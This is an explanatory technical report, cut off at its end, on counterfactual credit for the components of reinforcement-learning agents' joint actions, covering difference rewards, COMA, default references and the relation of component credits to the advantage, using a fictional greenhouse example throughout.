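# Counterfactual credit for the components of a reinforcement-learning agent's actions, and whether it explains the agent faithfully

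## What is being credited, and what would make the credit faithful?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect as much reward as possible. Many agents choose several things at once. For example, a greenhouse controller decides which heaters and fans to run, a treatment planner decides which drugs to combine, and a news recommender decides which articles to show. The agent, however, receives a reward only for the combination as a whole. People who want to explain the agent or train it faster need to know what each part contributed. A common method credits each part with the estimated change in value when the agent includes that part rather than leaving it out. This credit is counterfactual because it compares the agent's chosen combination with one it did not choose.

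A credit of +4 for the fan is easy to misread because it could be a claim about what the fan does to the greenhouse, what the agent has learned to expect from the fan, or why the agent switched it on. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

### States, policies and values

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, written s. For the greenhouse, the state might include the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the time of night. The agent then takes an *action*, a, and receives a *reward*, a single number. Its *policy*, π, assigns a probability to each available action in every state.

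An action can pay off long after the agent takes it, so the agent tries to maximise the *return*, which adds up all future rewards and shrinks the distant ones by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 one step later, and 8.1 two steps later.

The *state value* V(s) is the return to expect when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy throughout. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the return to expect when the agent starts by taking action a in state s, whether or not the policy favours that action, and follows the policy from then on. V is the average of Q over the actions that the policy might take, each weighted by its probability:

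V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The *advantage* of an action is its action value minus that average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes it as Adv(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as what the agent gains by departing from its policy for the next step only. An advantage therefore depends on the policy as well as the action, so an action that is well above average under a poor policy may be only average under a good one.

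The agent does not know V or Q and has to estimate them from experience. A learned estimate of either is called a *critic*. Actor-critic methods train a critic alongside an *actor*, which is the policy, and use the critic's estimates to guide the actor's training. *Learning to Factor Policies and Action-Value Functions* (2017) uses a critic that estimates only V, which is enough to estimate the advantage of the action the agent took. This critic does not take the action as an input, so on its own it cannot estimate a value for the same night with the fan off. Reading component credits from a critic requires one that estimates Q.

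### An action made of components

So far an action has been indivisible. Tavakoli, Fatemi and Kormushev (2020), in *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices*, write it as a tuple, (a¹, a², …, aᴺ), with one entry for each choice the agent has to make. For example, the Atari 2600 joystick has three positions on each of two axes and a button that is either pressed or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. Each entry of the tuple is a *component* (many papers write "sub-action"), and the whole tuple is the *joint action*. Q(s,a) is the value of the joint action, and its definition doesn't specify how to divide that value among the components.

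The components of an action can also be items chosen from a set, rather than controls on one machine. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Combinatorial Action Space*, He, Ostendorf and colleagues (2016) trained an agent to follow discussions on Reddit. At each step the agent chose a few of ten new comments to track, and the goal was to pick those that would become popular. Choosing three comments gives 120 possible joint actions. The researchers expected a set of comments to be worth less than the sum of its members' values, since comments in the same discussion tend to repeat one another.

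A component can also be the action of one member of a team. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates a wildfire that eight units (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight together. Each unit chooses one of 20 actions at every step, which gives the team 20⁸, or more than 25 billion, joint actions. All eight units receive the same reward. Unlike the heaters in a greenhouse, each unit is an agent with its own partial view of the fire, but the problem of dividing the reward is the same. Much of the work on component credit comes from research on teams.

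Researchers also use "credit assignment" to mean spreading credit over time, by working out which actions in a long sequence mattered. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), for example, defines causal credit for an action at one time step of a trajectory (the record of a whole run), relative to a baseline policy. Component credit instead concerns the parts of a single action, which the agent takes all at once.

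### A greenhouse on a cold night

This report uses one small example throughout. On a cold night, a greenhouse controller can switch on a gas heater (A), an electric heater (B) and a fan (C), in any combination. The numbers are fictional and stand for the true action values in this state. Each is the average return the controller would collect if it switched on exactly that combination of devices now and followed its policy afterwards.

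| Joint action | Devices switched on | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 0 |
| A | gas heater | 10 |
| B | electric heater | 9 |
| C | fan | 0 |
| AB | gas heater, electric heater | 8 |
| AC | gas heater, fan | 14 |
| BC | electric heater, fan | 8 |
| ABC | gas heater, electric heater, fan | 11 |

The best joint action is AC, with a value of 14, perhaps because a fan carries warm air to the plants from a gas heater in the corner. The two heaters together are worth less than either alone, which could happen if one gave enough warmth and the other only added cost.

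The basic measurement behind component credit is the *include-exclude difference*: the value of the joint action with a component minus its value without that component. The other components present at the time form the *context*. For a component i in a context K,

Δᵢ(K) = Q(s, K with i) − Q(s, K).

When the gas heater is on and the electric heater is off, the fan's difference is 14 − 10 = +4. When nothing else is on, it is 0 − 0 = 0. Both numbers are correct because the fan's worth depends on whether the gas heater is on. This dependence is an *interaction*. "The fan is worth 4" is therefore incomplete without saying which other components are on.

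### Why one reward leaves the shares open

Suppose that the controller runs AC and, with no randomness, receives a return of exactly 14. The only constraint on how the gas heater and the fan share this return is that their shares add up to 14. Shares of 10 and 4 satisfy it, as do 14 and 0, or 7 and 7. More nights of running AC add no information, because the same pair always brings the same total. The controller would have to try one without the other to learn anything about either.

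The same thing happens in a team, where, as Moghaddasi points out, a shared reward is identical after a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect. When the team does well, a crew that clears a well-placed strip of ground receives the same reward as a crew that soaks cells its neighbour has already soaked.

So far the problem has been missing data, which eight well-chosen nights would fix in the greenhouse. With 25 billion joint actions, nobody can fill in the table, so the agent has to rely on a critic to generalise from the combinations it has tried to those it has not. Moghaddasi trains a critic only on an estimate of the return after the action each unit actually took. Counterfactual credit depends on the other 19 actions open to that unit at that moment, but the critic receives no outcome for them. It can learn about them only from other moments when some unit chose them,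 and from whatever its shared network weights carry over.

Even a complete table of values leaves the definition of credit open. All eight greenhouse values are given above, and the fan's difference is +4 in one context and 0 in another. Giving the fan a single number requires choosing a context or a way of averaging over contexts, and more data cannot settle that choice. Shapley credit, for example, averages over all the orders in which the components could join.

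Tavakoli and colleagues met a related difficulty when they built Q as a sum of learned terms, some for single components and some for pairs or larger groups. Training has no unique set of terms to find. Suppose that, whenever the greenhouse's gas heater is on, we subtract 5 from its own term and add 5 to the term for the pair "gas heater and fan", whatever the fan is doing. Every total stays the same, and so do the agent's predictions, but anyone who took the gas heater's own term as its credit would now report a number lower by 5. The terms inside a network can therefore look like shares of value without being a well-defined measurement of anything.

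### Faithful and plausible

A component credit can be any number assigned to a component as its share or effect, so we need a standard for judging whether it is right. The most useful vocabulary comes from research on explaining language-processing models. Drawing on earlier work, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers had often failed to distinguish. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output.

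An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme case of each. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would enlighten nobody. If users were asked which features they would rely on and then shown their own answers as an explanation of the model, they would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model. A greenhouse display that gives a large credit to the gas heater and a small one to the fan also risks being plausible without being faithful. Growers would probably accept it because it matches what they expect of heaters and fans, and they would accept it just as readily if the manufacturer had typed in the numbers by hand.

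Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore does not test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are almost as wary of using an explanation's usefulness as the test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to what the model relied on.

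The confusion can do harm. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention (an internal weighting of the words in a text) on "he" and "she" while its predictions still relied on gender. A user who took the attention weights as the explanation would have concluded that the model was unbiased.

Faithfulness still has no agreed formal definition. According to Lyu and colleagues, researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run, and different tests often give conflicting results. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, because an explanation simplifies what it explains and so loses information. They call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no.

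Their definition concerns a reasoning process, but component credits are often meant to report a quantity. This report therefore defines faithfulness slightly more broadly. A credit is faithful if it correctly reports the quantity or process it is meant to explain, whether or not it looks plausible. Degrees of faithfulness are easy to state for quantities, but harder for the reasons behind a choice, which have no obvious unit of measurement. If somebody claims that the fan adds 3 when the gas heater is on, and it really adds 4, the claim is off by 1, in the same units as the reward.

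### Three things a credit may claim to explain

A credit may be meant to give the **real effect** of a component on reward. To check it, one would run the same night twice, once with the fan and once without, and compare the returns, repeating this many times if the outcomes are partly random. The check doesn't depend on how the controller works internally, except through the policy it follows afterwards.

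A credit may instead claim to report the agent's own **value estimate**. We can then compute the correct credit by giving the critic both joint actions and subtracting one output from the other. This is much easier than running the system through a second cold night, which is presumably why people are tempted to present the result as the real effect.

The third possible claim is about the agent's **choice**, meaning what led the policy to switch the fan on. That depends on how the actor turns a state into an action. A critic that helped train the actor may play no part when the actor runs.

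Suppose the critic's estimates match the table except for AC, which it values at 12. With the gas heater on, a fan credit of +2 then matches the critic's estimates exactly but is only half of the real effect, +4. And if the actor now always runs the fan when it runs the gas heater, without using the critic, neither +2 nor +4 causes it to switch the fan on tonight.

A critic's credits can be much further from the actions' real effects than in this example. Moghaddasi examined critics from four training runs on the wildfire task. They predicted the team's return well, with an R² (the share of the variation in returns that a prediction accounts for) of about 0.9. But the credits they gave to individual actions were 9 to 42 times larger than the credits he measured by returning to a saved moment of the fire and replaying it with different actions. This is one preprint about one simulator, and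 the ratios may well differ elsewhere, but it shows that a critic can predict total returns well while being very wrong about the differences between them.

A language model can contain information that it does not use. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which models encoded the tense and number of words even though neither was relevant to the task. Similarly, an accurate value for the fan somewhere in the agent, such as in its critic, does not prove that the actor used it to choose. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes a similar three-way division between behaviour, outcomes and predictions, but it credits features of the state rather than components of the action.

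The claim about choice is the hardest of the three to test, and researchers disagree about how to do it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models which always make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption because different sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list by different steps. Two greenhouse controllers could also make the same choice in every state, one by comparing eight value estimates and the other by following a fixed rule that pairs the fan with the gas heater. A method that works only from what the controllers switch on would have to give both the same explanation, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

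## How is the value of including or excluding one component computed?

When the greenhouse controller runs the gas heater and the fan (AC), the fan's credit of +4 comes from four steps:

1. Fix the state and the other components. It is the same cold night, with the gas heater on and the electric heater off.
2. Choose the *reference*, which is whatever takes the fan's place in the comparison. Here we choose "off".
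3. Find the value of both joint actions. AC is worth 14 and A is worth 10.
4. Subtract: 14 − 10 = +4.

If a₋ᵢ stands for the settings of all the other components and cᵢ for the reference, the credit of component i is

Q(s, a) − Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

This is a *leave-one-out* credit when the reference is "left out", because the context is everything else that the agent chose.

Step 1 fixes only the choices the agent makes at this moment. Without the fan, the plants might be colder an hour later, and the controller might then switch on the electric heater. The action value already includes such later reactions. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) also includes them, for a query that a team of language models may send. Its method replays the team's whole policy with and without the query, including what the models then tell each other and how they use that information.

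Step 3 is the hard step in practice, because the agent carried out only one of the two joint actions. If we have a simulator that can return to a saved moment, we can run the other one, as Moghaddasi did with his wildfires. Sometimes we can score any joint action directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Critic Multi-Agent Training for Scene Graph Generation*, trained a program to label the objects in a photograph and the relations between them, such as a person riding a bike. Each object's label was a component, so they could change one label, keep the others, and score the whole description again against the correct one. They decided against training a critic because, with 64 objects and 151 possible labels for each, they did not expect to have enough examples to make it accurate. If we can neither rerun nor directly score the joint actions, a critic has to estimate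 both values, and its estimates may be poor for combinations that the agent has never tried.

### Deletion

The simplest reference is nothing at all. We take the component away and ask what the rest would achieve without it.

The method goes back to work at NASA's Ames Research Center on large groups of learning programs. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), wanted to give each program its own payoff, in such a way that programs pursuing their own payoffs would also raise the group's total, G. Paying every program G is aligned with this goal, but in a large group the effect of any one program's move is lost among the effects of everyone else's. They therefore subtracted what the group would have earned if one program had made a fixed move instead:

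payoffᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, CLᵢ)

Here z is the list of every program's move, z₋ᵢ is the same list without program i's move, and CLᵢ is the fixed move. If the fixed move is a null move, the formula in effect removes the program from the group. Wolpert and Tumer called this payoff the "Wonderful Life Utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would have been without him. Their earlier *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* set the fixed move to zero throughout. Researchers now usually call such payoffs *difference rewards*.

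In the greenhouse, deleting a device has the same effect as switching it off. When the controller runs AC, the fan gets +4 and the gas heater gets 14 − 0 = +14.

Deleting a component works only if what remains can still be evaluated. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* studies a task in which each learning agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set. The goal is for the devices' errors to cancel out, so the score is the size of the average error over the chosen devices. If the set contains only one device, deleting it leaves an average over no devices, which is zero divided by zero. Other components can't be deleted at all. For example, a moving car always has some steering angle.

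Teams of language models include both kinds of case. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) considers a team in which several models each propose an answer and a router picks one to send out. If we delete a model, the router can still choose among the remaining answers. The paper contrasts this with pipelines that stop working without an intermediate member. If a planner writes a plan, a solver carries it out and a third model reviews the solution, deleting the solver may leave the reviewer with nothing to review. The value "without the solver" is then undefined, and collecting more data would not define it.

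In some chains, a later component can still run when an earlier one is removed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses two models, a Thinker and a Solver, which reads the Thinker's output before answering. To credit the Thinker, the method has the Solver answer the same question without that output, then subtracts the reward for the solo answer from the pair's reward. The Solver is not held fixed like the gas heater in the greenhouse example. Its policy stays the same, but it generates a new answer, so part of the difference in any single trial may come from chance variation in the Solver's answers rather than from the Thinker's help.

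### A default setting

When deletion is impossible or makes little sense, we can put the component at some standard setting instead. The question becomes what the agent gained by making this choice rather than the standard one. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describe difference rewards in this form:

difference rewardᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

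where cᵢ is a default action that the designer picks. The terminology is loose here. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the same term by the reward that the team would have received without the agent, which is deletion. Anyone comparing "difference rewards" from two papers should check which reference each one used.

The formula also uses r, the reward for a single step, rather than Q. A heater that burns gas now and saves the plants by morning could have a negative difference in immediate reward but a difference of +14 in action value. This matters less for training than for explanation because, as Moghaddasi points out, the learning algorithm adds up the rewards of later steps, so a fire crew still gets credit for a move that brings a reward only once the crew reaches the fire.

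*TRACER* (2026) uses a default inside a single agent's action. The agent is a language model that calls software tools, and for each tool a policy decides how much of the output to keep in the model's limited working text. The default is to keep everything. A tool's credit is the saving from trimming its output, minus the extra cost that the trimming causes later on:

creditᵢ = tokens savedᵢ − [Ĉ(s, a) − Ĉ(s, a with tool i's output kept in full)]

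Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, and Ĉ is a learned model's prediction of the later cost. Keeping none of the tool's output would have been an equally well-defined reference, but it would instead have measured the value of the retained text compared with having no text from that tool.

Foerster and colleagues consider the default difficult to choose in many applications. In the greenhouse, the choice affects the fan's credit. Suppose the standard practice is to run the fan all night, so its default is "on". When the controller runs AC, the fan's credit is 14 − 14 = 0. When the controller runs the gas heater alone, the fan's credit is 10 − 14 = −4. A component at its default setting always gets zero credit, however much the outcome depends on it.

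The default does not have to be something the agent could do. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer simulated 60 agents who each chose which nights of the week to go to a bar that was dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. They compared three fixed references, which were staying at home all week, going every night, and an "average" move that put a fraction of the agent in the bar on each night. When the agents had to pick a single night, none of the three was an available move. Agents that learned from the average reference did well in every version of the task. Agents that learned from the "every night" reference did badly when they had to choose only a few nights, but caught up when they had to choose six, because going every night is then close to the average move. All three payoffs reward the same improvements, and Wolpert and Tumer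 explain the different results by arguing that a reference close to an agent's typical behaviour subtracts more of the variation that the other agents cause.

### A fresh draw from the policy

Taking this idea further, we can let the agent's own policy supply the reference. Foerster and colleagues did this in their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA). For each agent, COMA takes the value of what the team did and subtracts the average value over everything that this one agent might have done, weighted by its policy:

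Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

The sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, including the one it took, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. This *policy-averaged credit* measures how much better the action was than what the agent usually does in that situation. It doesn't require choosing a default or removing a component from the system, so the reference is also defined for the chain of planner, solver and reviewer.

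Wolpert and Tumer had already proposed a payoff of this form, the "Aristocrat Utility", but found it awkward to use because a program's behaviour changes once it starts to pursue the payoff. That changes the probabilities in the average, so the payoff no longer matches the program's policy. They often used a fixed reference instead. In COMA, the average serves only as a baseline for training the policy, and Foerster and colleagues show that its expected effect on the training gradient is zero, which removes the circularity. Tumer and Wolpert did use the policy average on the faulty measuring devices, where it outperformed the other payoffs. With 1,000 devices, the resulting sets were up to twenty times better than those from a simple search.

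Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate policy for each unit. They could not rewind the game to replay a moment, so they used a critic. It takes the other units' actions as input and gives one output for each action the remaining unit could take, so a single pass is enough to compute the whole average. For a wildfire team like Moghaddasi's, such a critic would need 20 outputs rather than 20⁸. To test whether the reference mattered, they also trained a version that subtracted a learned V(s), which averages over the whole team's actions rather than one unit's. COMA won more often on all four maps, by 4 to 10 percentage points, although the margins of error overlapped on three of them.

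The method can also compute a separate credit for each objective instead of one for a single total. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by using a critic that estimates a value for each objective and computing COMA's credit for each one. If the agent controlled a greenhouse, for example, the fan could have a positive credit for plant health and a negative one for electricity.

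### When a component is either in or out

For a component that the agent simply includes or leaves out, the policy average takes a short form. Let Q₁ be the value with the component, Q₀ the value without it, and D = Q₁ − Q₀ the include-exclude difference. If the policy includes the component with probability p, the average is

pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₀ = Q₀ + pD.

Subtracting this from the value of what the agent did gives:

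- included: Q₁ − (Q₀ + pD) = (1 − p)D
- left out: Q₀ − (Q₀ + pD) = −pD

So the credit is the real difference D multiplied by the probability that the agent would have chosen otherwise.

Now suppose that the controller runs AC, having included the gas heater with probability 0.95 and the fan with probability 0.6. The gas heater's difference is 14, so its credit is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. The fan's difference is 4, so its credit is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The fan gets more than twice as much credit, even though the controller would lose 14 without the gas heater and only 4 without the fan. For a given difference D, an included component gets less credit the higher its probability p, and none if p is 1.

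This is mostly convenient for training. A policy that already includes the gas heater almost every time has little left to learn about it, and Foerster and colleagues attribute COMA's greater stability in training over one rival method to the shrinking signal. They also kept the policy somewhat random throughout training by setting a minimum probability for every action. With the lowest minimum they used, p could not exceed 0.99 in a two-way choice, and at that value the gas heater's credit would be 0.14. Someone who read that number as the heater's importance would wrongly conclude that the greenhouse could do without it.

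We can still recover the difference D by dividing the included component's credit by 1 − p, as long as p is below 1, or by subtracting the credit for leaving the component out from the credit for including it: (1 − p)D − (−pD) = D. Users can do neither if a display shows policy-averaged credits without the probabilities.

The credit is also ambiguous when one policy chooses all the components together. In COMA, each agent draws its own action separately, so p has a clear meaning. But a greenhouse controller might run the fan on 60% of such nights overall and on every such night when it runs the gas heater. If we redraw the fan without regard to the gas heater, p is 0.6 and the credit is 1.6. If we redraw it given that the gas heater is on, p is 1 and the credit is 0. Both are draws from the policy, so an explanation has to include which one was used.

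### How much the reference changes the result

The table gives the credits for the fan and the gas heater under each reference. Each device's credit is computed with the other device on and the electric heater off.

| Reference | Fan on | Fan off | Gas heater on | Gas heater off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted, or a default of "off" | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| A default of "on" | 0 | −4 | 0 | −14 |
| Redrawn from the policy | 1.6 | −2.4 | 0.7 | −13.3 |

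In every row, "on" beats "off" by 4 for the fan and by 14 for the gas heater, because the reference subtracts the same amount from each of a component's settings as long as the context and the policy stay the same. The reference therefore cannot change which setting of the fan looks best, but it can change which component looks most important, since it subtracts a different amount from each component. This makes credits much safer for comparing "fan on" with "fan off" than for ranking the fan against the gas heater.

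The choice of reference can also decide whether a component gets any credit. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, a router sends out model 1's answer with probability 0.8 and model 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. Suppose both answers are correct, but model 1 gets this question right only half the time. If the reference deletes model 1, its credit is 0, because model 2's correct answer goes out instead. If the reference redraws model 1's answer, the expected reward falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so model 1 gets a credit of 0.4 for doing better than usual.

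Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, measured how much the choice of reference changes Shapley credits in trained teams. Most of the contexts used to compute a Shapley credit leave out some agents, which must be replaced by something. They compared replacements that did nothing ("no-op"), acted at random, or copied the actions of another trained agent. One of their test games was *Harvest*, in which six agents pick apples and a tree stops producing once they have stripped it.

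According to Heuillet and colleagues, the agents' credits relative to one another made sense whether an excluded agent's actions were replaced with no-ops, random actions or copied actions, but the sizes of the credits differed widely. In *Harvest*, the credits computed with no-ops differed from those computed with copied actions by 73.1 reward units on average, while those computed with random and copied actions differed by only 20.5. The whole team earned about 450 units and one agent contributed almost nothing, so an equal share for each of the other five would be about 90. Switching between no-ops and copied actions therefore changed a typical credit by most of an agent's share.

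The researchers attributed the gap to damage by stand-ins that move around, which can strip trees and so lower the whole team's reward and the credits. They concluded that no-op was the most faithful of the three. But damage may not fully explain the gap. A stand-in that copies a trained agent also picks apples, so the team loses less when it replaces a real agent, and this also lowers the real agent's credit. In that case the smaller credit is correct, because it measures how much better the agent is than a substitute, whereas the no-op credit measures how much better it is than an agent standing still.

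The no-op credit did agree with deletion in one case the researchers checked. The sixth agent had a credit near zero, and the team's reward stayed at about 450 when they removed that agent from the map. This supports the sixth agent's credit, but the two methods could easily have disagreed for an idle agent that blocked a path.

When a component can take any value in a range, COMA's average is an integral rather than a short sum. One could estimate it from a random sample of actions, but the critic may have been trained on few similar actions. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2027) proposes SAFE, which draws the default from the agent's *replay buffer*, a store of its past experience. The credit is the critic's value for the actual joint action minus its value when the agent's own action is replaced with that past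 one. The defaults change as the agent's behaviour changes. In a simulated highway task, the most common default for two of the three cars was nearly straight steering during the first 100 training runs. After 100,000 runs, it was a left turn, which the cars had learned to make to avoid oncoming vehicles.

Cars trained with SAFE had a collision rate of 0.029 with two cars and one obstacle, and 0.091 with seven cars and two obstacles. COMA's rates were 0.859 and 0.423. But several of the rival methods, including COMA, could choose only from five coarse moves such as "left lane" and "faster", while SAFE controlled the steering angle directly, so these rates are weak evidence about the choice of default action. Huang also compared versions that all had continuous steering, using three cars and two obstacles. SAFE did better than versions whose default was steering straight ahead or the mean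 of 32 past actions, and better than a version of COMA that sampled random actions. This is a fairer test of the default, but each experiment had only three runs.

Huang found that using a single past action as the reference worked better than averaging the critic's values over 30 to 100 past actions. Huang suggests that more samples add bias, but averaging more draws from the same buffer makes the reference less noisy without changing its expected value. A single draw is a poor basis for an explanation, because the same steering angle in the same situation can get a different credit each time. The draw is also uniform over the buffer, so the comparison may be with an angle that the car used much earlier in training, on a different stretch of road.

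## How do component credits relate to the value function?

A credit based on one random reference is noisy, but averaging over many draws reduces the noise. If each reference is a whole joint action drawn from the policy, the average converges to the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). Credits for single components are less closely related to the advantage, and their sum can even have the opposite sign.

### The average gap is the advantage

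*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity in an appendix. Most of the paper explains how the words in a prompt raise or lower the probability of a language model's response. The appendix applies the same kind of comparison to actions.

Suppose that an agent in state s takes action a and then follows its policy. Call its return G(a). Now draw a reference action a′ from the policy, without regard to a, and let G(a′) be the return if the agent starts with a′ instead. The expected gap is

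E[G(a) − G(a′)] = E[G(a)] − E[G(a′)] = Q(s,a) − Σ π(a′|s) Q(s,a′) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The first step holds because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. The other two use the definitions of Q and V.

In the rest of this section, the greenhouse controller switches each device on with probability one half, independently of the others. All eight joint actions are equally likely, so V is the average of their values, 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5, and the advantage of running the gas heater and the fan (AC) is 14 − 7.5 = 6.5. The gaps between AC and the eight possible references are 14, 4, 5, 14, 6, 0, 6 and 3, which also average 6.5. Their standard deviation is about 4.7, so the average gap over 100 randomly drawn references would typically be within about 0.5 of the advantage.

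Liang and colleagues point out that the two runs may share randomness, such as the weather, provided that each run alone still has its usual distribution. Sharing doesn't change the average gap, because the proof doesn't require the runs to be independent, but it can make the individual gaps much less noisy.

The identity holds for true values, but a trained agent has only estimates. If separate networks estimate Q and V, their estimates may be inconsistent. The estimated advantage could then be positive for an action that the policy takes with certainty, even though the true advantage of such an action is always zero. Computing V by averaging the Q network's outputs over the policy avoids this particular error.

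### Why component credits don't add up to the advantage

When the controller runs AC, the policy-averaged credits are easy to find, since each is half of the relevant include-exclude difference:

- gas heater on: ½ × (14 − 0) = 7
- fan on: ½ × (14 − 10) = 2
- electric heater off: ½ × (14 − 11) = 1.5

They sum to 10.5, which is 4 more than the advantage.

To find where the extra 4 comes from, we can first fix one device at a time and average over the other two. With only the gas heater fixed at "on", the average value is 10.75, which is 3.25 above V. Fixing the electric heater at "off" changes the average by −1.5, and fixing the fan at "on" changes it by 0.75. These effects add up to 2.5, and the remaining 4 of the advantage comes from pairs. For example, fixing the gas heater at "on" and the electric heater at "off" gives an average of 12, which is 4.5 above V. Their separate effects add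 up to only 1.75, so the pair accounts for another 2.75. In the same way, the gas heater and the fan account for 1, and the fan on with the electric heater off accounts for 0.25, which leaves nothing for all three together.

The gas heater's credit of 7 is its own effect of 3.25 plus the full joint effects of its two pairs, 2.75 and 1. The other devices also get full credit for each of their pairs, so the sum of the credits counts every pair twice. The individual effects total 2.5 and the pair effects total 4, so the credits sum to 2.5 + 2 × 4 = 10.5. In general, if the policy draws the components independently, the sum counts the joint effect of k components k times. The credits add up to the advantage when there are no interactions.

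Double counting can also give the total credit the opposite sign from the advantage. Suppose the controller runs both heaters without the fan (AB). This joint action has a value of 8, so its advantage is +0.5. But the gas heater's credit is 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, the electric heater's is 8 − 9 = −1, and the credit for leaving the fan off is 8 − 9.5 = −1.5. Each credit is correctly negative, since changing any one device would improve on AB. Together, however, they wrongly suggest that AB is worse than the controller's average action, when it is slightly better.

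Rescaling the displayed credits so that they sum to the advantage can reverse their signs. For AB, the credits sum to −3 and the advantage is 0.5, so rescaling would multiply each credit by −1/6. This would make every negative credit positive, and three mistakes would look like good choices.

### Revealing the components one at a time

We can divide the advantage, Q − V, exactly among the components by revealing their settings one at a time. Before we know any of the controller's choices, the expected value is V. After each reveal, we average the value over everything still unknown, and once we know all the settings, the expected value is Q. Each component's credit is the change in expected value when we reveal its setting.

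In symbols, let v(K) be the average of Q over the policy's joint actions that agree with the chosen action on the components in K. If Kⱼ contains the first j components revealed, then

[v(K₁) − v(K₀)] + [v(K₂) − v(K₁)] + … + [v(Kₙ) − v(Kₙ₋₁)] = v(Kₙ) − v(K₀) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Every term in the middle cancels. This holds even if the policy does not choose its components independently, as long as each average is conditioned on the settings already revealed. Multi-agent researchers call this result the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma. It implies that if agents choose in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, and every choice has a positive step, the joint action must be better than average. Positive policy-averaged credits do not guarantee this.

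For AC, revealing the gas heater first raises the expected value from 7.5 to 10.75. Learning that the electric heater is off raises it to 12, and learning that the fan is on raises it to 14. The steps are 3.25, 1.25 and 2. Here are the steps for all six orders:

| Order of revealing | Gas heater on | Electric heater off | Fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 3.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
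| B, A, C | 6 | −1.5 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 7 | −1.5 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C, B, A | 7 | −1.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to 6.5, but the credit for leaving the electric heater off changes sign. The credit is positive if we already know that the gas heater is on, because a second heater would only have lowered the value. It is negative if we don't yet know whether the gas heater is on, because the greenhouse may have no heating at all.

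The table also shows that a component revealed last always gets its policy-averaged credit, which is 7 for the gas heater, 1.5 for the electric heater and 2 for the fan. Policy averaging treats every component as if it were revealed last, although only one component can be last in any order.

One drawback of the exact division is the amount of computation it needs. In Moghaddasi's wildfire team, the last step takes as little computation as a COMA credit, but the first step has to average over 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, combinations of the other units' actions. A program would have to sample these combinations or learn the averages.

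The second drawback is that someone has to choose the order. Some policies already have one because they choose the gas heater first, then the electric heater given that choice, and then the fan. The steps then track how the expected return changed as the controller set each device. If the policy chooses everything at once, there is no reason to prefer one order over another. Averaging over all six orders gives a form of Shapley credit, and in this example the electric heater's average is exactly 0.

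### Leaving a component out once, or for good

A leave-one-out credit based on Q measures how much expected return the agent loses by omitting a component now, when it can still use that component at the next step. This loss can be much smaller than the loss from removing the component permanently.

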